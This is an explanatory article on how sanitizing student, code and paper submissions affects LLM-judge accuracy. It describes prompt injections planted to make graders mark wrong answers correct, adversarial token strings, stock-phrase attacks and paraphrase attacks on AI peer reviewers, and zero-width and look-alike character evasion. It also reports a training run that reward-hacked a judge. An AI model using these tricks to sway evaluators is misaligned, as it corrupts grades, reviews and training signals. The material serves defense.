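# What Is Lost When Text Is Sanitized Before an Evaluator Judges It

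## Evaluators, attacks on them, and the kinds of sanitizer

An automated evaluator is a program that gives a verdict or a score on a piece of text, such as a student's answer, an essay, a piece of code or a scientific paper. In recent years, the evaluator has often been a large language model (LLM), called an LLM judge. The model receives the text being judged, called the submission, together with the operator's instructions, so whoever wrote the submission can attack the evaluator by planting words that push the verdict up. A common defense is a sanitizer, a step that changes, shortens or withholds a submission before the evaluator reads it, in order to remove an attack. But a sanitizer can mistake an honest answer in unusual notation for an attack and delete the content the evaluator was supposed to judge.

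### What an LLM judge does

An LLM judge works from a prompt that the operator assembles for each judgment. According to *JudgeStealer* (2026), the prompt usually contains the original question, one or more candidate responses, the criteria, and sometimes a reference answer. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey by Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, expresses this as $R = P_\theta(X_n, C)$, where $X_n$ is the set of $n$ submissions, $C$ is the context (instructions, criteria, worked examples), $P_\theta$ is the model and $R$ is the result.

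When $n = 1$, the judgment is pointwise, meaning the judge scores a single submission. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical prompt that has the judge write a step-by-step analysis and then a whole-number score from 1 to 10. When $n = 2$, the judgment is pairwise, and the judge picks the better of two submissions. Their order can affect the choice, so Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, ran every comparison in both orders. When $n > 2$, the judge can rank the submissions.

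A third common format is a yes/no check against a reference answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) writes it as $J(q, a^*, o) \rightarrow \{\text{YES}, \text{NO}\}$, where the judge receives a question $q$, a reference answer $a^*$ and a response $o$, and decides whether $o$ agrees with $a^*$. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) describes the verdict as depending on the difference between the model's scores for "No" and "Yes" as the next word, with the higher score deciding it. The judge has no third output that could signal a damaged submission.

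Some evaluators are reward models, which learn from examples to output a score directly. They usually give no explanation, and their criteria come from their training data instead of a prompt. A sanitizer can process text before either type of evaluator judges it.

### Where judges are at work

Judges were first used for benchmarking. Test suites such as AlpacaEval and MT-Bench have a judge compare or score the answers of competing models, because human graders are slow and expensive. Judges are also used in training. In the yes/no set-up of Zhao and colleagues, a YES becomes a reward of 1 and a NO a reward of 0, and the model being trained shifts towards answers that receive a 1. An error by the judge therefore affects what the model learns as well as the answer's score.

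Schools and exam boards are also experimenting with LLM grading. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, tried it on about 1,500 trial-exam essays from Estonia. They submitted each essay to the model nine times, once for each category of the official rubric, and compared its marks with those of two human assessors.

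In scientific publishing, *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) cites a survey in which 53% of reviewers reported using AI. For its 2026 meeting, the AAAI conference provided one clearly labeled AI review, without a score, for each of 22,977 papers, as Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. The system converted every PDF to plain marked-up text before review but also gave the model the original PDF. Even so, survey respondents complained that it misread some equations and tables.

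A smaller example is a grading service shared by several schools. Its judge marks short mathematics answers YES or NO against a reference answer, scores code out of ten, and scores essays on a rubric. When two essays compete for a prize, the judge picks one. Every submission first passes through a sanitizer, and the judge sees only the sanitized version. Nearly all the students are honest, but a few have heard that the judge is a language model and may try to manipulate it.

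### How a submission can sway the verdict

One of the mathematics questions asks students to write one eighth as a power of two. The reference answer is 2⁻³. A student wrongly answers 2⁻⁴ and adds a sentence telling the grader that a teacher has already checked the answer and that the grader should record it as correct.

A human marker would dismiss an instruction planted in a submission, but a model judge may follow it. The service joins its own instructions, the question, the reference answer and the submission, and the model processes them as a single run of text. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) that a language model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions and only predicts what comes next. Operators try to mark the boundary. The Estonian prompt, for example, describes the essay as the text inside triple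 quotation marks, but a student can type those marks too.

A payload is the part of a submission meant to manipulate the evaluator. A payload written as an instruction, like the sentence about the teacher, is a prompt injection. In *Important You should give me full credits!*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) tested a prompt injection on a small open model that was grading student answers. They measured the model's attention, roughly the weight it places on each sentence as it produces its output. After they inserted the injection, attention to the grading rubric fell a little, and the injected text received more attention than the rubric did.

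### Three kinds of payload

Instructions are the best-known kind of attack. Li, Filippov and colleagues wrote five templates, which overwrote the rubric, substituted another question, supplied a false reference answer, replaced the grading task or gave the grader a role to play. They also tried a related attack that contains no command. It placed 32 invented grading examples, all with full marks, before the student's answer so that the model would continue the pattern. In each case the student's own answer stayed in the submission unchanged, which matters for any sanitizer because an attacked submission may still contain an answer that deserves a mark.

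Other attacks use strange character sequences. An attacker with access to a model's internals can run an automated search for strings of symbols and word fragments that shift the verdict but mean nothing to a person. Such strings tend to have very high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text looks to a language model. Li, Wu and Liu report perplexities of a million or more for strings from this type of search, and 1 to 100 for the more natural strings they found by another method. Strange character sequences also include the special markers that chat systems use internally to separate speakers' turns.

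Ordinary-looking phrases and style are the hardest kind of payload to isolate. Zhao and colleagues found that many judges would accept a response consisting only of a stock phrase of the sort that opens a worked solution. They first noticed this when a training run collapsed. The model under training had stopped solving problems and was producing little besides these openers, which the judge kept rewarding. Nobody had attacked the system, so a training process that rewards YES verdicts can find a payload without a dishonest author.

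When an AI reviews a paper, the paper's wording can itself be the attack. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, raised AI review scores by rewording only the abstract, about 3.5% of a paper's text. Kaneko (2026), in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, raised scores with paraphrases that human annotators judged close in meaning to the originals. Kaneko argues that earlier work had conflated two weaknesses, following injected instructions and being sensitive to wording. Sensitivity to wording would remain even if AI reviewers stopped following injected instructions. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026), edits that change how the reviewer understands a paper work far better than edits that polish its surface.

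Any feature of a submission that bears on the verdict the evaluator is supposed to give is legitimate signal. Review forms commonly ask about presentation, and a clear abstract makes a paper better, so good writing can be both legitimate signal and payload. A sanitizer cannot cut out such a payload because it isn't in a separate passage.

### The sanitizers, from light to heavy

Li, Xu and colleagues divide defenses into prevention, which alters what the judge reads, and detection, which skips the evaluation when a suspicion score crosses a threshold. Their prevention category includes changes to the operator's prompt, such as an added warning or a clearer delimiter. These changes are not sanitizers because they leave the submission unaltered. The remaining defenses fall into five types.

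Cleaning characters is the lightest kind of sanitizing. The sanitizer deletes or replaces characters such as invisible ones, control codes, chat markers and unusual variants of ordinary letters and digits. Most honest submissions pass through unchanged. But it does nothing about a payload written in plain words, and Li, Wu and Liu report that it hardly helped one judge for this reason.

Extracting the final answer keeps only the stated result, such as the contents of an answer box or the last line. This removes any payload in the surrounding text, but it also removes the student's working. Whether losing the working matters depends on what the mark is for. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) studies rubric grading of students' mathematics solutions, where missing intermediate steps and partial credit affect the score, so the working is much of what the judge has to assess.

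In paraphrasing, another language model rewrites the whole submission. This is meant to disrupt attacks that depend on exact wording. Retokenizing, a similar method, splits words into different fragments from those the judge normally receives. Li, Xu and colleagues warn that this can make the judge less accurate on submissions that contain no attack.

A sanitizer that removes or refills suspicious passages needs a detector to mark them. It then either cuts the marked passages or uses a model to replace them with new text. After refilling, the judge reads a smooth submission that includes text the student didn't write.

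The heaviest kind of sanitizer rejects the whole submission. A guard model (a separate model that checks for attacks) or a perplexity threshold flags submissions, and flagged ones never reach the judge. Someone must then decide what score they get. When Li, Filippov and colleagues compared defenses, they gave each flagged answer the score it had received before they added the attack, but a real grading service would not have that score.

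The order is rough. An extractor may delete 95% of the characters and leave the rest exactly as the student typed it, while a paraphraser keeps the length and can change every word.

| Sanitizer | What it aims to remove | What it could take with it |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning characters | Invisible characters, chat markers, odd symbols | Exponents, mathematical signs, letters of other scripts |
| Extracting the final answer | Anything outside the answer itself | Working, units, conditions, an answer in an unexpected place |
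| Paraphrasing the whole | Payloads that depend on exact wording | Precise terms, code syntax, the student's own errors and style |
| Removing or refilling passages | Text that a detector marks as an attack | Quotations, code comments, unusual arguments |
| Rejecting the whole submission | The entire attacked submission | Every correct answer in a submission that the detector flags |

### Wrong verdicts and silent deletions

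The two errors that matter to the schools are false rejection, when the judge calls a good submission bad, and false acceptance, when it calls a bad submission good. If the judge gives a score instead of a yes or no, these errors are marks that are too low or too high.

Papers can use "false positive" for either error. Zhao and colleagues use it for a judge's YES to a worthless response, which is a false acceptance. Li, Xu and colleagues, who also test detectors, use it for an honest response that the detector flags as an attack, which can lead to a false rejection if the service then gives that response no marks. A low false-positive rate may therefore mean that few attacks succeed or that few honest students are wrongly flagged, depending on whether it was measured on a judge or a detector.

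Sanitizers can cause either error. Deleting text usually loses marks, which can lead to a false rejection. A sanitizer can also raise a score by correcting mistakes. In the Estonian rubric, 9 of the 27 points are for spelling, punctuation and formatting, so a paraphraser that fixes an essay's spelling before the judge counts the mistakes gives the student points for corrections the student didn't make.

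Some wrong marks on sanitized submissions would have occurred anyway, because judges also err on unsanitized text. In the Estonian trial, the models' total scores differed from the average of the two human assessors by between 2.7 and 5 points out of 27, depending on the model and the school year. Collateral damage covers only errors on honest submissions that are caused by the sanitizer. Identifying it requires knowing how the judge would have marked the original.

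In normal operation nobody knows, because the deletion is silent. Suppose another student answers the question about one eighth correctly but in an unusual form, typing 2⁻³ with superscript characters. A cleaning rule that replaces superscripts with ordinary characters turns this into 2−3, which is two minus three. The sanitizer has followed its rule and returned valid text. The judge compares that text with the reference answer and returns NO, which is the right verdict on what it received. No component has failed, so the log shows no error, and the student's NO looks the same as that of a classmate who got the question wrong.

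Deleting more text does not reliably expose the damage either. Zhao and colleagues gave their judges some responses that consisted of only a blank space or a colon, and several judges often answered with an ordinary YES. In pairwise judging, a damaged essay loses to the other essay, and in training, a damaged solution earns a reward of 0, just as a wrong one does. Only an outright rejection is a distinct event that the service could record, and even that is lost if the service scores the rejected submission as zero.

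## Deciding what the evaluator needs to see

Before choosing a sanitizer, the operator has to list the features of a submission that are relevant to the verdict. Which features are relevant depends on the question the evaluator has to answer.

Spelling is the simplest case. A student who writes that "accelaration" equals force divided by mass has understood Newton's second law, so a physics grader should ignore the misspelling, and correcting it before grading would do no harm. In the Estonian essay exam, where spelling earns points, the same correction would make the mark wrong. Capitalization can matter even in physics. MW stands for megawatt and mW for milliwatt, a unit a billion times smaller, so a cleaner that converts everything to lower case can make a right answer and an absurd one look the same.

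Writing style is mostly noise to an evaluator judging whether an essay's argument holds up, but it may be nearly all the evidence of who wrote the essay. A school that suspects a student of handing in someone else's work will learn little from a paraphrased copy, because the paraphraser has replaced the author's writing habits with its own.

Comments in code are notes for human readers, and with rare exceptions the computer skips them when it runs the program. Deleting them removes a convenient place to hide a payload and doesn't change whether the program is correct. But the grading service gives code one score out of ten, and if that score covers maintainability (how easily another programmer could take over the code) as well as correctness, the grader needs to see the comments. A payload is also evidence if the school wants to know who tried to cheat.

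The operator therefore needs to list what the evaluator must see for each criterion. The Estonian rubric has nine categories, and a sanitizer that is harmless for eight of them can still remove what the evaluator needs to judge the ninth.

### An ideal judge never gains from sanitizing

Information theory sets a limit on what any sanitizer can do. Let $Y$ be the true quality of a submission, such as correct or wrong. Let $X$ be the submission as the student wrote it, $T$ the sanitizer, and $T(X)$ the text that the judge reads. The mutual information between $Y$ and $X$ is the amount by which reading $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$:

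$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Here $H(Y)$, the entropy, is the uncertainty about $Y$ before reading $X$, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards, both in bits. If half the answers to a question are correct and reading an answer always reveals whether it is correct, the mutual information is one bit.

The data-processing inequality states that

$$I(Y;T(X)) \leq I(Y;X)$$

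for any sanitizer that sees only $X$. The proof is short. Because the sanitizer works from $X$ alone, the information in the original splits into two parts:

$$I(Y;X) = I(Y;T(X)) + I(Y;X \mid T(X))$$

The last term is the information about quality that a reader of the sanitized version could still gain from the original. It cannot be negative, and it is zero only if $T(X)$ is sufficient for $Y$, meaning that the original adds nothing about $Y$ once the reader has $T(X)$.

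Sufficiency depends on which submissions the sanitizer merges. Turning different submissions into the same text is harmless only if each was equally likely to be correct. Removing trailing spaces from a mathematics answer should pass this test.

An ideal judge, one that makes the best possible use of whatever it reads, can therefore never gain from sanitizing. If judging the sanitized text were better, the judge could run the sanitizer on the original itself. This holds even when the submission contains a payload, such as a sentence claiming that a teacher has already approved the answer. An ideal judge would treat that sentence as one more fact about the submission, and perhaps as a hint that the student was unsure.

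The inequality assumes that the sanitizer sees only $X$. If the sanitizer also looked up the student's earlier work, it would bring in new information, and the inequality would no longer apply. The inequality does apply to a paraphrasing model, which may have learned a lot of mathematics in training but gets all its information about this student's answer from the answer itself. It also holds if the sanitizer reads the question and the reference answer, as long as the judge has them too.

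### Forty answers that become one

Suppose a question asks students to write one hundred as a power of ten. Thirty students correctly type 10², and ten wrongly type 102. A cleaner then applies a standard Unicode rule that replaces the raised 2 with an ordinary 2, so all forty submissions read 102.

Before the cleaning, a judge could get all forty submissions right. Afterwards it can't tell the correct ones from the wrong ones. The best it can do is answer YES every time, which accepts the ten wrong submissions, since answering NO every time would reject the thirty correct ones. Each original carried 0.81 bits of information about correctness, which is all the uncertainty in a split of thirty to ten, and each cleaned version carries zero.

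The same count works for any sanitizer and any set of answers that someone has already marked. Group the submissions by the text they turn into, count the correct and wrong ones in each group, and add up the smaller counts:

$$\text{fewest possible errors} = \sum_t \min(c_t, w_t)$$

where $c_t$ and $w_t$ are the numbers of correct and wrong submissions that come out as text $t$. An operator can compute this without running a judge at all. It only helps with short answers, though. Hardly any two essays come out of a sanitizer identical, so the count for essays would be close to zero however much the sanitizer had deleted.

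Ten errors is also the minimum, and an actual judge can do much worse. A judge that compares 102 with the reference answer 10² will say NO to all forty submissions and reject thirty correct ones. To make only ten errors, it would have to know how the cleaner works and that most of the students whose answers appear as 102 wrote 10².

If no student had typed 102, the cleaner would not merge any right answer with a wrong one, so its output would be sufficient and the floor would be zero. The literal judge would still fail all thirty students. Sufficiency only guarantees that some judge could recover the right verdict, and the service may not have that judge. A length check would also miss the problem, because the answer has three characters before and after cleaning.

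### Why a fallible judge can gain

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure of information for an observer with limited abilities. Its example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. By the ordinary measure, the messages contain as much information about the opponent's plans as the plain text does, since someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but a reader who can't decrypt them learns almost nothing.

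The definition replaces the ideal observer with a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, the set of prediction methods that the observer is able to use. Each method $f$ takes a text $x$ and gives a probability $f[x](y)$ to each possible value $y$ of the quality. The observer's remaining uncertainty is whatever the best method in the family leaves:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right]$$

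Usable information is the drop in this uncertainty when the observer gets the text instead of no text at all, written $\varnothing$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \rightarrow Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible method, $I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \rightarrow Y)$ is ordinary mutual information and the data-processing inequality holds. The inequality can fail when $\mathcal{V}$ is smaller. For example, if $t$ decrypts $X$ and $\mathcal{V}$ contains only methods for reading ordinary language, then $I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \rightarrow Y)$ is close to zero and $I_{\mathcal{V}}(t(X) \rightarrow Y)$ is greater.

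Xu and colleagues describe this as creating usable information by computation. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes the same effect more cautiously, as making existing information more usable without adding any. The cautious wording is better for sanitizers, because a sanitizer can't recover a step the student left out and can only add one of its own.

Sanitizing a submission can help a fallible judge even when there is no attack. Converting a solution from a format the judge reads badly into one it reads well is a mild form of decryption. Removing a planted instruction helps for a similar reason. An ideal judge would ignore the instruction, but a judge that tends to obey such instructions can't do this reliably, so deleting it makes the rest of the submission usable again.

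Usable information can never be negative, because Xu and colleagues require every predictive family to include the option of ignoring the text. A deployed LLM judge is one fixed predictor and may not have that option, so a payload can make its judgments worse than if it had read nothing. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that the version of the measure for single cases, pointwise $\mathcal{V}$-information, can be negative, which means the model would do better by ignoring the input.

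In simplified form, the pointwise score is $\log_2(p/p_0)$, where $p$ is the probability the judge gives the true verdict after reading the submission and $p_0$ is the probability it would give without reading it. Suppose 40% of the answers to a question are wrong, and a judge given only this rate assigns "wrong" a probability of 0.4. If the judge then reads a wrong answer containing a payload and lowers that probability to 0.05, the score is $\log_2(0.05/0.4)$, or −3 bits. If a sanitizer removes the payload and the judge instead assigns "wrong" a probability of 0.8, the score rises to +1 bit.

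The same sanitizer may turn another student's 10² into 102. Without reading that student's answer, the judge would give "correct" a probability of 0.6. If that probability is 0.9 after the judge reads the original but 0.15 after it reads the sanitized version, the score falls from about +0.6 bits to −2 bits.

A sanitizer can also make a fallible judge less accurate by removing text that an ideal judge wouldn't need. For example, a program's code determines what it does, so an ideal judge could assess its correctness with the comments deleted. But a fallible judge that has to check two hundred lines just by reading them may need the comments to follow the code. The operator's list should therefore include features that help the judge understand a submission, even if they earn no marks.

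The information an evaluator can use in a text depends on the evaluator, so a sanitizer that improved one judge's evaluations may worsen those of its successor. If the newer judge mostly ignores planted instructions, removing them helps it less, while deleting text from honest submissions may hurt its evaluations as much as before.

An operator can estimate usable information from a sample of marked submissions. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error, which typically shrinks with the square root of the sample size. But as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* notes, such estimates assume that the predictor's training and test data come from the same distribution. Attackers can change their payloads once they learn what a sanitizer removes, so an estimate from last year's attacks may not hold this year.

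### Removing names from résumés in France

A French field experiment tested the effect of removing identifying details from what human evaluators read. A 2006 law required firms with more than fifty employees to use anonymous résumés, but the government never issued the decree needed to enforce it. Between November 2009 and November 2010, the public employment service, Pôle Emploi, tried anonymous résumés in eight départements. *Evaluation de l'impact du CV anonyme* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2011) reports the results.

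*Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials, reports that 1,005 firms, 62% of those invited, agreed to take part. For each vacancy, an adviser at the employment service picked a pool of suitable candidates. A random draw then decided whether the firm received their résumés as usual or without the block of personal details at the top, which included the name, address, age and sex. With anonymous résumés, the adviser also arranged the interviews, so the employer learned who the candidates were only when they met.

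The researchers compared minority candidates, who made up about half of the total, with the rest. The minority group consisted of immigrants, children of immigrants and residents of deprived neighborhoods. Anonymity was meant to help these candidates but hurt them instead.

| Share of candidates invited to an interview | Résumé with name | Anonymous résumé |
|---|---|---|
| Minority candidates | 9.5% | 4.6% |
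| Other candidates | 11.9% | 17.8% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 2.4 | 13.2 |

Behaghel and colleagues reported in 2011 that the gap widened by 10.9 points, while J-PAL gives 10.7. The confidence interval in the main analysis excluded zero. The gap also widened in every robustness check, but in some the change was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The evidence was weaker for hiring, where the gap widened by 3.5 points, with an interval from 7.6 points wider to 0.7 points narrower.

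The researchers checked several explanations. Employers who received names might have favored minority candidates because they knew they were being watched. But when the researchers followed 146 of these establishments after the experiment, they found no substantial change in the relative chances of the two groups. The firms that volunteered might also have been unusual. J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* reports that participating firms that saw names were twice as likely to interview minority candidates as firms outside the trial. Anonymity would then have stopped employers who were inclined to favor minority candidates from doing so. This can't fully explain the result, because the effect was also negative among firms that reported no measures against discrimination.

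Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015), in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, combine this self-selection with a second explanation, that the missing details would have softened other negative signals in the résumé. An employer who sees a gap in a candidate's work history may blame the candidate, but may instead blame a shortage of jobs if the résumé shows that the candidate lives in a deprived neighborhood. The 2011 report raised the same possibility for spelling mistakes by people whose first language isn't French. The explanation was still a hypothesis then, as the researchers were still analyzing the content of the résumés. Later analysis supported it. According to J-PAL, participating firms gave less weight to interrupted work histories when the candidate was from a minority.

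This explanation has to fit with an older finding, from studies that send employers fictitious applications, that the same résumé gets fewer interviews under a minority name. Behaghel and colleagues reply that such studies make the résumés identical on purpose. Real résumés differed between the groups, and a name or address can soften a weakness only if the résumé has one. A sanitizer tested only on tidy, artificial answers could look harmless for a similar reason.

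Text sanitizers can remove context in the same way. A student proving that the square root of two is irrational may begin, "Suppose, for contradiction, that it equals a fraction." If a sanitizer deletes "Suppose, for contradiction, that," every remaining word is the student's own, but the proof now seems to start from a false claim. A list of what the evaluator needs should therefore include any feature that changes the meaning of another.

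The same anonymous résumés also removed a bias. When male recruiters could see names, women had a 1 in 27 chance of an interview and men had a 1 in 5 chance. Without names, the chances were 1 in 6 for women and 1 in 13 for men. The effect ran the other way among female recruiters, so women's chances hardly changed on average, and the average alone would not have revealed the two large effects.

The trial measured who got interviews and jobs but had no independent measure of who deserved them, so it can't show that sanitizing made employers judge less accurately. Firms filled their vacancies as often and as quickly as before, and similar shares of new employees passed their trial periods. A mandatory scheme might have worked differently, since it would have included the firms that stayed out. The government nevertheless dropped the policy in 2015, partly because of these results.

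Results from other countries were more favorable. IZA World of Labor's *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination* reviews trials in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. In most of them, minority candidates had a similar chance of an interview to comparable majority candidates once applications were anonymous. France was an important exception. The review suggests that the French résumés may not have been fully anonymous, because schools and language skills could still hint at a candidate's neighborhood or origin. In Gothenburg, anonymity raised the interview chances of both women and migrants, but only women also received more job offers. At a European economics institute, anonymity lowered women's chances of an interview because it prevented the institute from favoring them.

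Anonymity may also change who applies. The French trial could not measure this because advisers chose the candidates before the draw. In an online experiment with a simulated labor market, Boring, Coffman and colleagues (2026) found that hiding gender and age made people who didn't fit the stereotype for a technical job more likely to apply. Students might likewise change how they write once they know what a sanitizer deletes.

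IZA World of Labor advises employers to check, before hiding any information from recruiters, whether those recruiters discriminate against minority candidates, favor them or treat them equally. An operator can run a similar check on a judge by changing one feature, such as the spelling or the comments, in a set of already marked submissions and seeing which way the verdicts shift.

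## Cleaning characters and special tokens

A character cleaner applies fixed rules to single characters or short sequences, regardless of what the surrounding sentence means. An operator can therefore predict which submissions a rule will change, which is much harder with a paraphraser. Each common rule undoes a real attack but also damages some kind of honest answer.

### Normalizing variant characters

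Unicode, the standard nearly all software uses for text, gives each character a number called a code point. It often has more than one way to encode text that looks the same. For example, "é" can be one code point or an "e" followed by a combining accent. Normalization rewrites such variants in a single form so that software can compare them.

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (Unicode Standard Annex #15, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent characters should always look and behave the same, as the ohm sign and the Greek capital omega do. Compatibility-equivalent characters, such as ² and 2, stand for the same abstract character but may look different. Normalization Form C (NFC) merges only canonical equivalents, while Form KC (NFKC) merges both kinds.

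An attacker can spell a forbidden phrase in circled, extra-wide or bold mathematical letters. NFKC converts all of these to plain letters, which makes it attractive as a defense. But the annex warns that NFKC and the related form NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text", since they can remove distinctions that matter to the meaning. It compares them to converting everything to upper or lower case, and says they may cause trouble in mathematical notation in particular.

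NFKC turns 10² into 102. It also replaces ¼ with a 1, a fraction slash and a 4, so a student who correctly answers 2¼ appears to have written 21/4, which is 5.25. In a history essay, a superscript footnote number 2 after "1789" changes the year to 17892.

Normalizing letters also loses information. *Stringalign* (2026) shows that NFKC turns a mathematical Fraktur T into an ordinary T. The same rule turns the bold v of a velocity vector into the plain v that usually stands for speed. According to the developer paultendo in *confusable detection without nfkc*, the designers of the programming language Rust chose NFC over NFKC because mathematicians want to use pi and a variant form of pi as separate symbols.

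Some cleaners go further than NFKC. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a system for detecting AI-written text, splits each character into a base and its combining marks, then deletes the marks. Losing accents may matter little to a detector, but in a mathematics answer the same step would reverse a student's claim by turning x ≠ 3 into x = 3, because Unicode decomposes ≠ into an equals sign and a combining slash.

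Normalizing text could still help a judge that reads unusual characters badly. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained fourteen models that differed only in their tokenizers, which split text into the pieces a model reads. All fourteen struggled with special Unicode formatting and technical notation. The models were small, with about a billion parameters, but the pattern persisted at the larger scales the researchers tried.

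The tokenizers also differed in how they normalized Unicode, so a judge's tokenizer may turn a superscript into an ordinary digit even if the sanitizer left it unchanged. An operator can check by converting a few answers to tokens and back. If 10² comes back as 102, the judge does not receive the exponent.

None of the normalization forms changes plain ASCII text (the unaccented letters, digits and punctuation on an English keyboard). NFKC therefore leaves 10^2 intact, but it turns 10² into 102, so a student who types a proper exponent loses the mark. In its FAQ, the Unicode Consortium recommends NFC for general text and considers NFKC most appropriate for restricted domains such as identifiers, which include user names and variable names.

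A grading service could search an NFKC copy of the text for known attack payloads and give the judge an NFC copy. *Institutional Books* (2026), a project that cleans the text of scanned books, similarly stores an NFC version that preserves everything visible. It makes an NFKC version only to decide whether two passages are the same, and never stores it or shows it to users.

### Stripping invisible characters

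Some Unicode characters take up no space on the page. An attacker can insert them inside words, so that a person sees normal text while the model receives unfamiliar fragments. Deleting such characters is probably the most successful of these cleaning operations, at least for English.

Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested it on nine detectors of AI-written text. These are also automated evaluators, but they classify documents by authorship rather than quality. The main tests used 2,160 English documents from the RAID corpus, two thirds of them written by humans. Shill and Nandi set each detector's threshold to wrongly flag about 1% of unaltered human documents, then attacked both the human and the machine texts.

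Inserting zero-width characters caused one detector to flag 98% of the human documents as machine-written. Cleaning brought this back to 1% and returned all nine detectors to their original performance. The cleaner restored 97% of the attacked documents byte for byte. The other 3% differed only because the cleaner also applied NFKC normalization, which changed characters already in the original documents.

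That 3% did no visible harm to the detectors, since a flattened superscript is weak evidence of whether a person wrote the text. Flattening would be riskier for a judge of mathematics answers, because exponents are more common there and the verdict can depend on one.

Invisible characters are less disposable than English text makes them seem. In Persian, most letters join to their neighbors, and writers use the zero-width non-joiner to keep two letters apart within a word. *PerSpaCor* (Ebrahimkhani and Ansari, 2025) calls it essential for separating characters properly. The Unicode Consortium's standard on security mechanisms gives the example of a Persian word that means "a letter" with the non-joiner and "names of" without it. A cleaner that deletes the character replaces one real word with another, so even a spelling check may not detect the change.

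The same standard gives examples from other scripts. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is incorrect without its non-joiner. The usual Sinhala spelling of "Sri Lanka" needs the opposite character, a zero-width joiner, and removing it changes the first syllable's appearance to one the standard calls unacceptable.

In Tamil, by contrast, joiners matter in only one case, and *grapheme-kit* (2026), a software library for Tamil and Sinhala, removes them from Tamil text. Whether a zero-width space is meaningful also depends on where the text came from. *Institutional Books* notes that it marks possible word and line breaks in languages such as Thai and Khmer, which don't put visible spaces between words. Scanning software inserts it so inconsistently that the project treats it as noise, but a Thai student typing an essay may have put it there on purpose.

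*DeBERTa-ConPara* deletes every character in Unicode's "format" category, including the zero-width joiner and non-joiner, regardless of what they do in the text. A more careful cleaner could follow the Unicode Consortium's rules for identifiers, which allow these two characters only where they affect how the neighboring letters connect. It would then keep a non-joiner between two Persian letters that would otherwise join, but remove one from the middle of an English word. According to the standard, this check should have little effect on speed, because the characters are rare and it seldom has to run.

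*DeBERTa-ConPara* also reports that an earlier version of its system cleaned both the training examples and the texts to be judged. Cleaning the training examples was a mistake because it removed the attacked texts that the detector could have learned from. The current version trains on raw text and cleans text only when judging it.

### Replacing look-alike letters

The Cyrillic а and the Latin a look the same in most fonts but have different code points. Swapping one for the other can get a phrase past a filter or cause a model to misread it. NFKC does not undo the swap because the two are different letters in Unicode, so a cleaner needs a table of replacements.

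Shill and Nandi compared a short table with a long one. They chose the short one to match the attack in RAID, and nearly all of its 47 pairs match a Cyrillic or Greek letter with the Latin letter it resembles. The long one contains 1,861 mappings to ASCII characters, taken from the Unicode Consortium's full list of confusable characters. They also tried both tables on a second corpus, DetectRL, which has a different look-alike attack.

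| Corpus | Table | Substituted characters reversed | Clean documents rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAID | 47 pairs | 99.3% | 2.8% |
| RAID | Full list | 99.9% | 15.3% |
| DetectRL | 47 pairs | 61.8% | 0.8% |
| DetectRL | Full list | 98.0% | 2.0% |

The full list reversed more substitutions than the short table but did not make the detectors work better. The difference in substitutions reversed was especially clear on DetectRL, where the short table missed more than a third. Against RAID's look-alike attack, the detectors recovered 86% to 104% of their original detection rate with the short table and 80% to 105% with the full list. The full list also increased false positives on clean human documents for four of the nine detectors, while the short table increased them for none.

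Even the short table restored only 31% of the attacked RAID documents exactly, mainly because of one missing character. RAID's attack replaces a capital I with either a Greek or a Cyrillic look-alike, and the table covers only the Greek one. The text was readable again, but any document that had received the Cyrillic version no longer matched its original exactly.

The full list does damage when used to rewrite text because it was made to test whether two strings look alike, for instance whether a new user name imitates an existing one. It therefore merges everything that could be confused. In the Unicode Consortium's own worked example, the digit 1 becomes a lower-case l. The standard states that nobody should use these mappings for normalization.

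The order of the steps also matters. In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, the developer paultendo found characters that confusables.txt and NFKC map to different Latin letters or digits. For example, confusables.txt maps the long s of eighteenth-century printing to f, which it looks like, while NFKC maps it to s, which it means. Fourteen of the 31 are styled versions of the digits 0 and 1. If a cleaner applies NFKC first, a bold 10 becomes a normal 10, but if it applies the full confusables list first, the result is "lo". Shill and Nandi replaced look-alikes before applying NFKC, so the conflicting entries could take effect. The developer advises applying NFKC first, then using the list only to flag suspicious strings, never to rewrite them.

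Even a short table can make correct text wrong in some subjects. The 47 pairs turn the Greek letters α, ν, ρ and κ into a, v, p and k. If a physics student correctly writes density as ρ = m/V, the table changes it to p = m/V, where p would normally mean pressure or momentum. The formula a = rα, which relates linear to angular acceleration, becomes a = ra. The table also turns the Cyrillic Н, which Russian physics texts use to abbreviate the newton, into a Latin H, so a force of five newtons becomes an inductance of five henries.

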